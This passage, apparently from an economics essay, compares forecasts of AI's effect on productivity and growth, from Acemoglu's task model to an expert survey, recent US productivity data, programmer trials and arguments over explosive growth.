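| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | December 2025 | Productivity | Ten years | All exposed tasks | Rises every year | 1.8 |
| CBO | February 2026 | TFP | 2026 to 2036 | – | – | 0.1 |

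The CBO's figure comes to about 1 per cent over ten years, close to Acemoglu's. Third Way, a Washington think tank, describes it as a boost to TFP. AEI, another think tank, reports that the CBO expects the whole economy to grow by only 1.8 per cent a year through 2036, because lower immigration will slow workforce growth, while the Trump administration expects 3 per cent. Lawder and Cowan report that the CBO's forecast undercuts the administration's case for lower interest rates, which relies on productivity gains from AI. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had made the same case. The Federal Reserve's policymakers forecast overall growth without separating out AI. According to the newsletter *AI's phony war?*, they too expect less than 2 per cent a year over the next decade.

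### Different measures and different decades

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts measure different things. Goldman's 1.5 points is growth in labour productivity, while Acemoglu's 0.07 is growth in TFP. The OECD team reports both measures, and its labour productivity figure is about one and a half times its TFP figure. At that ratio, Goldman's forecast is equivalent to about 1 point of TFP growth, which is about fifteen times Acemoglu's figure rather than more than twenty.

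The forecasts also cover different periods. Goldman's ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI. Its economists noted that earlier productivity booms started some twenty years after the breakthrough, when about half of businesses were using the technology. In an article for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu contrasts his estimate with Goldman's prediction of 7 per cent more world GDP "over the next decade", although Goldman's ten years had not yet started.

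In October 2023, Goldman put dates on its forecast: it expected AI to add 0.1 points to US GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034 (reported in Advisor Perspectives, 2023). If the boost rises in a straight line between those years, GDP would be about 2 per cent higher by the end of 2034. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over almost the same decade. Goldman's forecast is therefore at most about twice as high when both are compared on the same measure and over similar years.

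The bank has kept roughly to this timing. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) puts potential growth, the rate the economy can sustain, at about 2.1 per cent a year until 2029, with AI speeding it up early in the next decade. But Goldman has become more pessimistic about jobs. In March 2026, Fortune reported Goldman's baseline forecast that AI would eventually displace 6 to 7 per cent of US workers. By July, according to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs*, Briggs expected about 9 per cent within the decade.

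McKinsey's forecast shows how easily these numbers get mixed up. Acemoglu's article gives it as an extra 3 to 4 percentage points of growth a year until 2040, while Cunningham lists it as 0.1 to 0.6. The higher figure probably includes all automation, and the lower one only generative AI.

### The same multiplication with other inputs

The remaining differences come mostly from the inputs. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume that cognitive work makes up about 60 per cent of the economy and that AI makes the people who do it 30 per cent more productive, so output rises by 0.60 × 0.30, or 18 per cent. Unlike Acemoglu, they don't deduct anything for tasks that aren't worth automating. In a more optimistic version, they also add one percentage point to annual growth from faster innovation. Output then nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of 33 per cent without AI.

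Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula unchanged, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out, but they choose different values from the research literature and get 0.68 points a year. They also tried a method that doesn't use tasks. If AI repeats what electricity did for Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3 points a year, and if it repeats what computers did for the United States around 2000, it adds 0.8. These comparisons are a useful guide to what a big technology can do, but they assume that AI is one.

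A made-up example shows how little each input has to change. Suppose that AI could affect half of all work instead of 20 per cent, that half of that work is worth automating instead of 23 per cent, and that the average cost saving is 25 per cent instead of 14.4:

0.50 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or 6.25 per cent in ten years

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The result is over nine times Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent and close to Aghion and Bunel's median, although no input is more than two and a half times as large as his. The 25 per cent has to be a saving on total costs, so with labour at 53.5 per cent of costs, firms would need to save about 47 per cent of the labour in each task. If they saved only 25 per cent of the labour, the result would be 3.3 per cent.

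Besides multiplying, the OECD team models how industries affect one another. Cheaper business services lower costs for the firms that buy them, which adds to the gain. Baumol's cost disease works against this, because industries where productivity barely improves, such as personal care, can take up a growing share of the economy and lower average productivity growth.

### Which inputs have moved

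Acemoglu's estimate of exposure to AI now looks too low, for a reason unrelated to progress in AI. In the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, the scores of a quarter, half and three quarters are convenient labels for bands in which AI could do up to 50 per cent, 50 to 90 per cent and 90 to 99 per cent of a task. Arnon argues that Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so his cut-off at one half excluded the whole middle band.

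Arnon puts the middle band back and gets an exposure of 40 per cent. Using the raw scores as weights gives 38 per cent, and a broader definition that includes the band below gives 48 per cent. Acemoglu's cut-off is defensible if only nearly complete automation counts, but he doesn't describe it that way. Restoring the middle band would by itself double his forecast to about 1.3 per cent.

The forecasts also differ in how much they assume AI will save. Arnon's seven studies of AI at work report gains of roughly 10 to 55 per cent, with an average of about 25, so Acemoglu's 27 per cent holds up well for the tools of 2023 and 2024. But Acemoglu keeps savings fixed for ten years, whereas Arnon lets them rise to 40 per cent over the coming decades. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reports experiments that suggest a faster rise, but they cover professional tasks that suit language models,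 so they are weaker evidence about the rest of the exposed work.

The share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate is still a guess. Arnon uses the same 23 per cent from computer vision. So does an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of Europe by Florian Misch and colleagues, which also keeps Acemoglu's exposure and savings almost unchanged and finds a gain of about 1 per cent in five years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* assumes that automation always pays, because running a model costs almost nothing next to a professional's wage. This is a large part of why its estimate is 20 per cent in ten years, when the same savings give about 1.6 per cent with Acemoglu's other inputs. But firms also have to pay to connect the system to their own data and to have someone check its work.

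The speed of adoption is also uncertain. Arnon assumes that AI will spread like personal computers and the internet, which 40 to 50 per cent of workers were using after a decade. He therefore forecasts a gain of only 1.5 per cent by 2035, despite doubling the exposure, rising to 3.7 per cent by 2075.

Forecasters borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The low estimates from Penn Wharton and the IMF use Acemoglu's most doubtful number. On the high side, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumes that AI raises productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, citing Goldman and Baily's team.

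According to Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, Acemoglu thinks his forecast would change considerably only if AI affected a larger share of tasks within ten years or made new discoveries. Arnon's correction raises the share of tasks affected. Of the task-based estimates in the table, only the optimistic version by Baily and his co-authors includes discoveries.

### A survey of economists and AI specialists

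All these forecasts combine a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how that will affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the two by asking people what they expected overall and then what they would expect if AI progressed at a given speed. The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026.

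The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Most of the economists study growth and technology, and about a third work on AI. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, so the team reweighted their answers.

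Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days.

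An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The descriptions covered what AI can do, and the team told respondents that actual use might lag behind those abilities.

The economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 per cent on average, moderate 47 per cent and rapid 14 per cent. These are the median forecasts for yearly US GDP growth:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
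|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expected growth of 2.0 per cent a year up to 2029 if AI progress is slow, and 2.6 per cent if it is moderate. Their overall forecast of 2.5 per cent is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. They also expected TFP to grow by 1.2 per cent a year, up from 0.97 per cent recently. That increase is about three times what Acemoglu expects AI to add, though some of it may come from other sources.

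No group's median forecast came close to explosive growth, even for a world in which AI outperforms people at most things. But the economists became much less certain. For the late 2040s, if AI progress is rapid, their median range ran from 1 per cent growth at the tenth percentile to 7 per cent at the ninetieth.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and much less about the economics. Acemoglu's own position fits this view, since he says that something close to AGI would completely change his forecast. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among the economists they surveyed. They divided the total variance in the forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts:

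- 78.7 per cent is each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress.
- 16.1 per cent is disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI progress.
- 4.9 per cent is each economist's uncertainty about how fast AI will progress.
- 0.3 per cent is disagreement between economists about how fast AI will progress.

About 98 per cent of the disagreement, then, is about the economy. The economists also disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of less than 7 per cent, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about 1 percentage point to growth, so raising its chance from 7 to 20 per cent raises the overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Their forecasts of growth under rapid progress differ far more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

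The 98 per cent is probably too high. The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single case, so it counts a disagreement over which of those is more likely as a disagreement about the economy. Correcting this would not reverse the result, because the economists' median forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues mention a more serious problem, which is that "rapid" has no upper limit, so two people can accept the same description and imagine very different machines. They also suspect that the survey's charts of past growth pulled answers towards the historical average, and that the sample missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham may therefore still be right about the disagreement between Acemoglu and those who expect AGI within a few years.

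The survey weakens step 2 of the argument from modest forecasts, the claim that forecasts would be much higher if highly capable AI were near. When the economists were told to assume such AI by 2030, their median growth forecast rose to only 3.3 per cent. They explained that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and that energy, chips and an ageing population would hold growth back. A separate expert panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

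If the respondents are right about how slowly economies change, their answers weaken the case for a boom. The answers also show that someone can expect very powerful AI and still forecast low growth, so a low forecast doesn't show that such AI is far off. Some respondents counted existential risk among the things that might hold growth down if AI progressed rapidly.

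## Do the productivity figures up to late 2026 confirm the modest forecasts?

Step 1 of the argument from modest forecasts also includes the claim that productivity statistics currently show no clear AI effect. Scherer goes further, saying there are no measurable gains in the economy as a whole. That is roughly true of the national figures and of most companies' accounts. It is much harder to defend for computer programmers, whose work researchers have measured more closely than almost anyone else's.

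### US output per hour

US labour productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, though nobody has shown that AI is the reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 on 5 November. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent, because output grew by 3.7 per cent and hours worked by only 0.1 per cent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter means little, since the Bureau also raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, and Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns that quarterly figures often swing widely. Over a full year, productivity rose 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

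Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. The extra 0.7 points a year is ten times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to TFP. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the start of 2023 and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 per cent a year.

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the acceleration, which began about a month after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, before firms could have reorganised anything around it. Productivity had also fallen in 2022, which makes growth measured from that low point look fast. The average since 2019 includes the first year of the pandemic, when restaurants and hotels sent home many workers whose output per hour is low, raising the average output per hour of those still working. Labour's share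 of output has dropped to 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could lower the share, but it has been declining since about 2000.

Some press reports do connect the growth with AI. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* links the jump in late 2025 to heavy business investment in AI, and ColoradoBiz cites economists who say this investment is boosting output while hiring slows. But spending on AI is different from gaining by using it. When a company builds a data centre, the construction work and any equipment made in the country count towards GDP at once, whether or not the data centre proves useful. Imported chips don't add to GDP. The building work raises output per hour only if the people doing it produce more per hour than the average worker.

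Once the servers are running, they count as capital, and extra capital raises output per hour without raising TFP. If they stood idle, measured TFP would fall. TFP is therefore a better test of Acemoglu's forecast than output per hour. But the Bureau publishes its main TFP figures only once a year, and those figures reflect the business cycle, better management and measurement errors as well as AI. Karger and colleagues put recent TFP growth at 0.97 per cent a year, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the growth came from AI.

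### What executives report

Researchers can ask companies about AI directly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest international survey of this kind, covering nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. More than two thirds used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

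These answers make it unlikely that AI explains the faster national growth. An extra 0.7 points a year comes to about 2.1 per cent over three years. If it all came from a tenth of firms of average size, each would have needed a gain of about 21 per cent. The gain needed would be smaller if it were concentrated in very large companies, and executives may miss gains that their employees keep to themselves.

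The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues also report that employees expect AI to increase employment by 0.5 per cent.

A US survey gives a more optimistic picture of the present. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 executives, most of them chief financial officers. On average, the executives estimated that AI raised productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025, which would account for most of that year's growth if it held across the economy. But the gain the researchers calculated from the firms' revenue and employment was much smaller. They think this is probably because revenue takes time to arrive. Executives who have just paid for a new tool may also overrate it, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.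 Most of these firms had made only shallow use of AI, mainly by buying subscriptions.

The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap between personal impressions and company accounts when it surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Eighty per cent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and called its effect significant. Use had spread in the meantime. The share scaling AI across their organisations rose from 38 to 44 per cent, and among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent.

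The 37 per cent that critics quote as a sign of failure is about earnings, which are a poor measure of productivity. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition pushes prices down, and profits can stay flat even though each worker produces more. The figure is better evidence against the idea that AI is already making its users rich.

McKinsey's respondents also come from organisations that are unusually keen on AI. Nearly nine in ten of these organisations use it regularly in at least one part of the business. The US Census Bureau surveys firms of every size, and its figures available by August 2026 showed 22 per cent using AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. Most American firms are small, so the share of workers using AI could be much higher. But because most firms don't use AI, they have had little opportunity to gain from it.

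IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis of nearly 500,000 earnings-call transcripts. The share of sentences about productivity that mentioned AI rose from 1.5 per cent in late 2022 to 15.6 per cent in late 2025, though executives often meant future benefits.

### Programmers with and without AI

The finding that AI slows programmers down by 19 per cent comes from a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who maintain large public software projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about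 two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. After finishing, they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, AI could not appear to save time merely by producing longer code or more small changes. Screen recordings showed the programmers spending less time writing code and more time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions.

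Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their trial. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, so AI could help them less than it would help someone starting afresh. The trial is good evidence that AI didn't help such programmers in early 2025, and even better evidence that people misjudge how much it helps them.

Scherer cited the slowdown in May 2026, three months after METR (2026) had published a follow-up that points the other way. It started in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks:

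| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten programmers from the original trial, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later result rules out zero effect. But the experiment had become hard to run, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, especially at $50 an hour instead of the original $150. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also calls them very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

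METR's later survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, produced much larger estimates (METR 2026). The median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. Respondents also thought AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the trial in which programmers felt faster but were slower, so these answers deserve little weight. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

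Company records avoid the problem of self-reporting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 programmers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for approval.) Monthly pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the starting level.

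Only part of that increase came from AI. When the researchers compared programmers with colleagues in the same month, to remove changes that affected everyone, AI use accounted for a rise to 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted AI, give about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, even though a target can tempt people to split their work into smaller pieces, and the company did not have to reverse a larger share of pull requests.

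The setting was favourable, with enthusiastic managers and no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They also did not measure the value of the extra code.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer to measuring the value of the extra code. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier. Programmers who used autocomplete and both kinds of AI agent saved 180 per cent more changes to their code. They worked on 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, which are finished versions for people to use. More new apps also appeared in four large app stores, but total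 use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the stores.

Demirer and colleagues blame bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and launch the software, and writing code faster doesn't help much with those stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, lower than the 0.5 Acemoglu uses for tasks in general.

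A simple case shows how tight that limit is. Suppose software needs only writing and reviewing, with equal weight, and that each starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

Y = (½ × writing⁻³ + ½ × reviewing⁻³)^(−1/3)

If writing code becomes 2.8 times as productive and reviewing does not change, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited writing would raise output by only 26 per cent. Larger gains require moving programmers from writing to reviewing, or automating reviews too. The company that He and colleagues studied automated some of its reviews. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Bottlenecks can therefore ease, though nobody yet knows whether quality will suffer over several years.

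Thirty per cent more releases for the same effort means each release takes 23 per cent less effort, slightly below the 27 per cent saving that Acemoglu took from experiments with much weaker AI. His assumption about savings has therefore held up better for finished work than the progress of the tools would suggest. Software is also a small part of the economy. If programmers earn 2 per cent of US wages, his method gives a TFP gain of 0.02 × 0.23 × 0.535, or 0.25 per cent. This single occupation would then provide over a third of his ten-year forecast if the additional releases are as valuable as the old ones. The app store figures give reason to doubt that they are. Spread over three years, the gain is only 0.08 percentage points a year.

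### Gains that arrive late or go uncounted

GDP counts only what people pay for, so when someone asks a free chatbot to translate a letter instead of paying a translator, they are better off but measured output falls. Something similar can happen inside firms. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI. The seller's revenue disappears from the statistics, and the replacement may add little to them because it cost little to make. These gains are real, but nobody has a reliable total for them. GDP already missed free online services before AI, so the uncounted gains would have to have grown quickly to hide a large acceleration in productivity.

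Firms also have to change how they work, and that effort can lower measured productivity at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the effect in their 2021 paper "The Productivity J-Curve". Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units, and it assigns five of them to organise its data and redesign its procedures for AI. Output falls to 95 units for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. The five are producing something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count new procedures as output. If the work succeeds and they return to their old jobs, the firm may make 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by 16 per cent, although the firm makes only 10 per cent more than it did at the start. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like a J.

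The paper applied this reasoning to computers and calculated that US TFP was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once investments of this kind were included. But the J-curve predicts weak productivity in the early years, and productivity would also be weak if AI were a disappointment. The theory can therefore explain missing gains without giving any reason to expect them.

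The best-known precedent is the computer. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labour productivity had been growing by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973. From 1995 to 2004 it grew by nearly 3 per cent a year, and computers and the industries that made heavy use of them accounted for much of the increase. Growth then slowed again. It would have been wrong to conclude in 1987 that computers would never raise productivity, but the growth rate only about doubled, and only for about a decade. The precedent supports waiting before judging AI's effect on productivity, and it also supports Acemoglu's expectation of a few fast years within an unremarkable longer period.

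### What could the statistics detect?

National productivity growth varies a great deal from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. In the Bureau's annual figures since 2000, it ranges from about −1.5 per cent in 2022 to about 5 per cent in 2020, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 percentage points. An average over several years is steadier:

standard error of the average = standard deviation ÷ √(number of years)

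For a three-year average, the standard error is 1.5 ÷ √3, or about 0.9 points. If we use only 2007 to 2019, which leaves out the pandemic, the standard deviation is about 1.1 points and the standard error about 0.6. By the usual rule, an effect can be distinguished from noise once it is twice the standard error. With three years of data, we could therefore detect an AI effect only if it were at least about 1.3 to 1.7 points a year, depending on which period we use.

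Turning the formula round gives the number of years each forecast would need before its effect became visible, if that effect arrived at a constant rate:

| Forecast of AI's effect | Points a year | Years needed, deviation of 1.5 | Years needed, deviation of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 1,800 | about 1,000 |
| CBO | 0.1 | 900 | about 480 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | about 19 | about 10 |
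| Goldman Sachs, after wide adoption | 1.5 | 4 | about 2 |
| Explosive growth | about 28 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

This is a rough guide, because some of the forecasts are for TFP or GDP and the calculation treats them all as labour productivity. It also assumes that each year's growth is independent of the last and that we know exactly what growth would be without AI. We don't know that, so the real waits would probably be longer. Even corrections to the data can be larger than the effect Acemoglu expects. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, mainly because it had overestimated hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That 0.2-point change is about three times his yearly figure.

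Batten's figure and the latest year together give productivity growth of about 2.5 per cent a year since the start of 2023. That is 1 point faster than from 2007 to 2019, but the difference is only a little over one standard error for a period of almost four years. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from half a point slower to two and a half points faster. That range includes both an AI effect of zero and the full 1.5 points that Goldman Sachs expects after wide adoption.

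The data show that growth is not explosive now and that AI is not already adding several points a year. They don't distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from one ten times higher. Several of the higher forecasts haven't been tested at all. Goldman's dated version, for example, has the effect starting in 2027 at 0.1 points a year. Step 2 of the argument, that the statistics would already have moved if powerful AI were near, is therefore evidence only against AI that firms already use widely enough to add well over a point a year.

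Company surveys could distinguish between the lower forecasts sooner than the national figures could. Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expect a 1.4 per cent gain in labour productivity, which corresponds to a TFP gain of about 0.9 per cent at the OECD's ratio. By the end of 2028, that TFP gain would exceed Acemoglu's total for the whole decade.

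## Can a modest ten-year forecast rule out explosive growth?

The statistics show that growth is not explosive now. To argue that it will not become explosive within ten years, critics of the boom story have to rely on forecasts such as Acemoglu's. His forecast is a poor basis for that claim because it assumes that AI affects only 4.6 per cent of the economy's work. The same kind of model produces a boom if AI takes over most of the work.

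### Why small changes are a poor guide to large ones

Hulten's theorem uses each task's share of the economy from before the change, but large savings alter those shares. When one task can't easily replace another, people buy only a little more of a task that becomes much cheaper. Total spending on that task falls, so further savings on it add less to output, and tasks that have not improved take up more of the economy. The OECD team built this effect, known as cost disease, into its forecast. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) calculate that it took 20 percentage points off the total growth of US TFP between 1948 and 2014.

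By contrast, the theorem underestimates the losses from harmful changes. It gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output for the oil shocks of the 1970s. The corrected figure is 0.61 per cent, because an economy can't easily do without oil.

If AI doubles productivity at some tasks, the whole economy gains less than the theorem predicts, so the correction does not by itself support the case for a boom. Output can still rise enormously, but only if AI takes over so many tasks that few bottlenecks remain.

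### What happens when tasks become free

A simple example shows how the gains build up. Suppose that output depends on many equally important tasks, that people do all of them, and that every worker is equally good at each. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value Acemoglu uses, his formula for output becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/y over all tasks)

where y is the amount of each task that gets done. At the start, y is 1 for every task, so output is also 1. Now suppose AI does a share s of the tasks for nothing and in unlimited amounts. For those tasks, 1/y falls to zero. The workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour. The average of 1/y is then (1 − s) × (1 − s), and

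Y = 1/(1 − s)²

The table compares this with two other calculations. One applies Hulten's theorem to a 100 per cent cost saving. The other assumes that the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere, which gives 1/(1 − s).

| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output by Hulten's theorem | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |
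| 20% | 1.20 times | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 1.50 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.90 times | 10 times | 100 times |

The figures in the theorem's column depend on measuring the change as a cost saving. If we measured it as a rise in productivity, which is infinite for a free task, the theorem would give an infinite gain. The two versions agree when changes are small, but here they differ so widely that neither is reliable.

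AI would have to make 73 per cent of all tasks free within ten years for this formula alone to produce a decade of explosive growth, which means an almost fourteenfold rise in output. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would have to make 84 per cent of tasks free.

The example leaves out most of what makes automation slow and expensive. Real AI systems need chips, electricity and supervision. If AI made people ten times as productive at half of all tasks, instead of making those tasks free, output would rise to 2.3 times its original level rather than 4 times. At 90 per cent of tasks, it would rise to 6.8 times rather than 100 times. The example also assumes that a displaced accountant can become an electrician immediately, that land and buildings never run short, and that the elasticity stays at 0.5 however much the economy changes. Finally, it gives only a single jump in output, and growth returns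 to its old rate once AI stops taking over new tasks.

Even with these qualifications, the example shows that Acemoglu's framework allows a boom. His forecast is low only because he assumes that AI affects few tasks and saves just part of the labour in them.

### The case for explosive growth

Growth can stay high after the jump only if something keeps driving it. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy that AI could do this by replacing labour, the one major input that an economy cannot manufacture, and several economists have since made the same argument. If a third of income goes to capital, doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26 per cent. But if machines could also do everything workers do, doubling the machines would double output, and firms could reinvest the extra output in more machines.

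This alone would not be explosive. When machines do all the work, output grows as fast as the stock of machines:

growth = (share of output invested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Suppose an economy invests 20 per cent of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5 per cent of that capital each year to wear. Growth is then (0.20 × 0.4) − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. To reach 30 per cent with the same investment rate, each unit of capital would have to produce more than four times as much. AI workers might be cheap enough to make that possible, but full automation doesn't guarantee it.

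The stronger argument for explosive growth is that machines could also do research. Doubling their number would then double output with existing methods and also improve those methods, so output would more than double. Everyone could use the improvements at once, because ideas, unlike machines, can be shared without limit. A similar loop may have driven growth for much of history, when larger populations had more ideas and better ideas fed larger populations. That loop weakened once richer families began having fewer children, but firms would build more AI workers as they grew richer.

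In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find three causes of faster growth plausible: this loop, a rapidly expanding AI workforce, and a burst of output if automation happens quickly. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's. But they think high confidence in such growth would be a mistake, because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how quickly land, energy and capital would run short.

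In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. They eventually become able to do everything if human work has a maximum complexity, but full automation never arrives if there is always more complex work for people to do.

### The case against explosive growth

The main objection is that some essential tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this objection in a 2019 paper, showing that such bottlenecks can keep growth ordinary even as machines take over more and more tasks. They also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research, so their paper supports either side depending on whether the last tasks are automated.

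In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion in economic data. He reasoned that ever-cheaper computing could cause one only if it easily replaced other inputs, and the data did not suggest that this was about to happen. His tests predate the present generation of AI, but the history of computing still supports his conclusion. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes a comparison by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2 per cent. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit total output.

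The comparison is strong evidence that an abundance of one kind of work does not cause a boom, but weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly every kind, since computers never came close to doing so.

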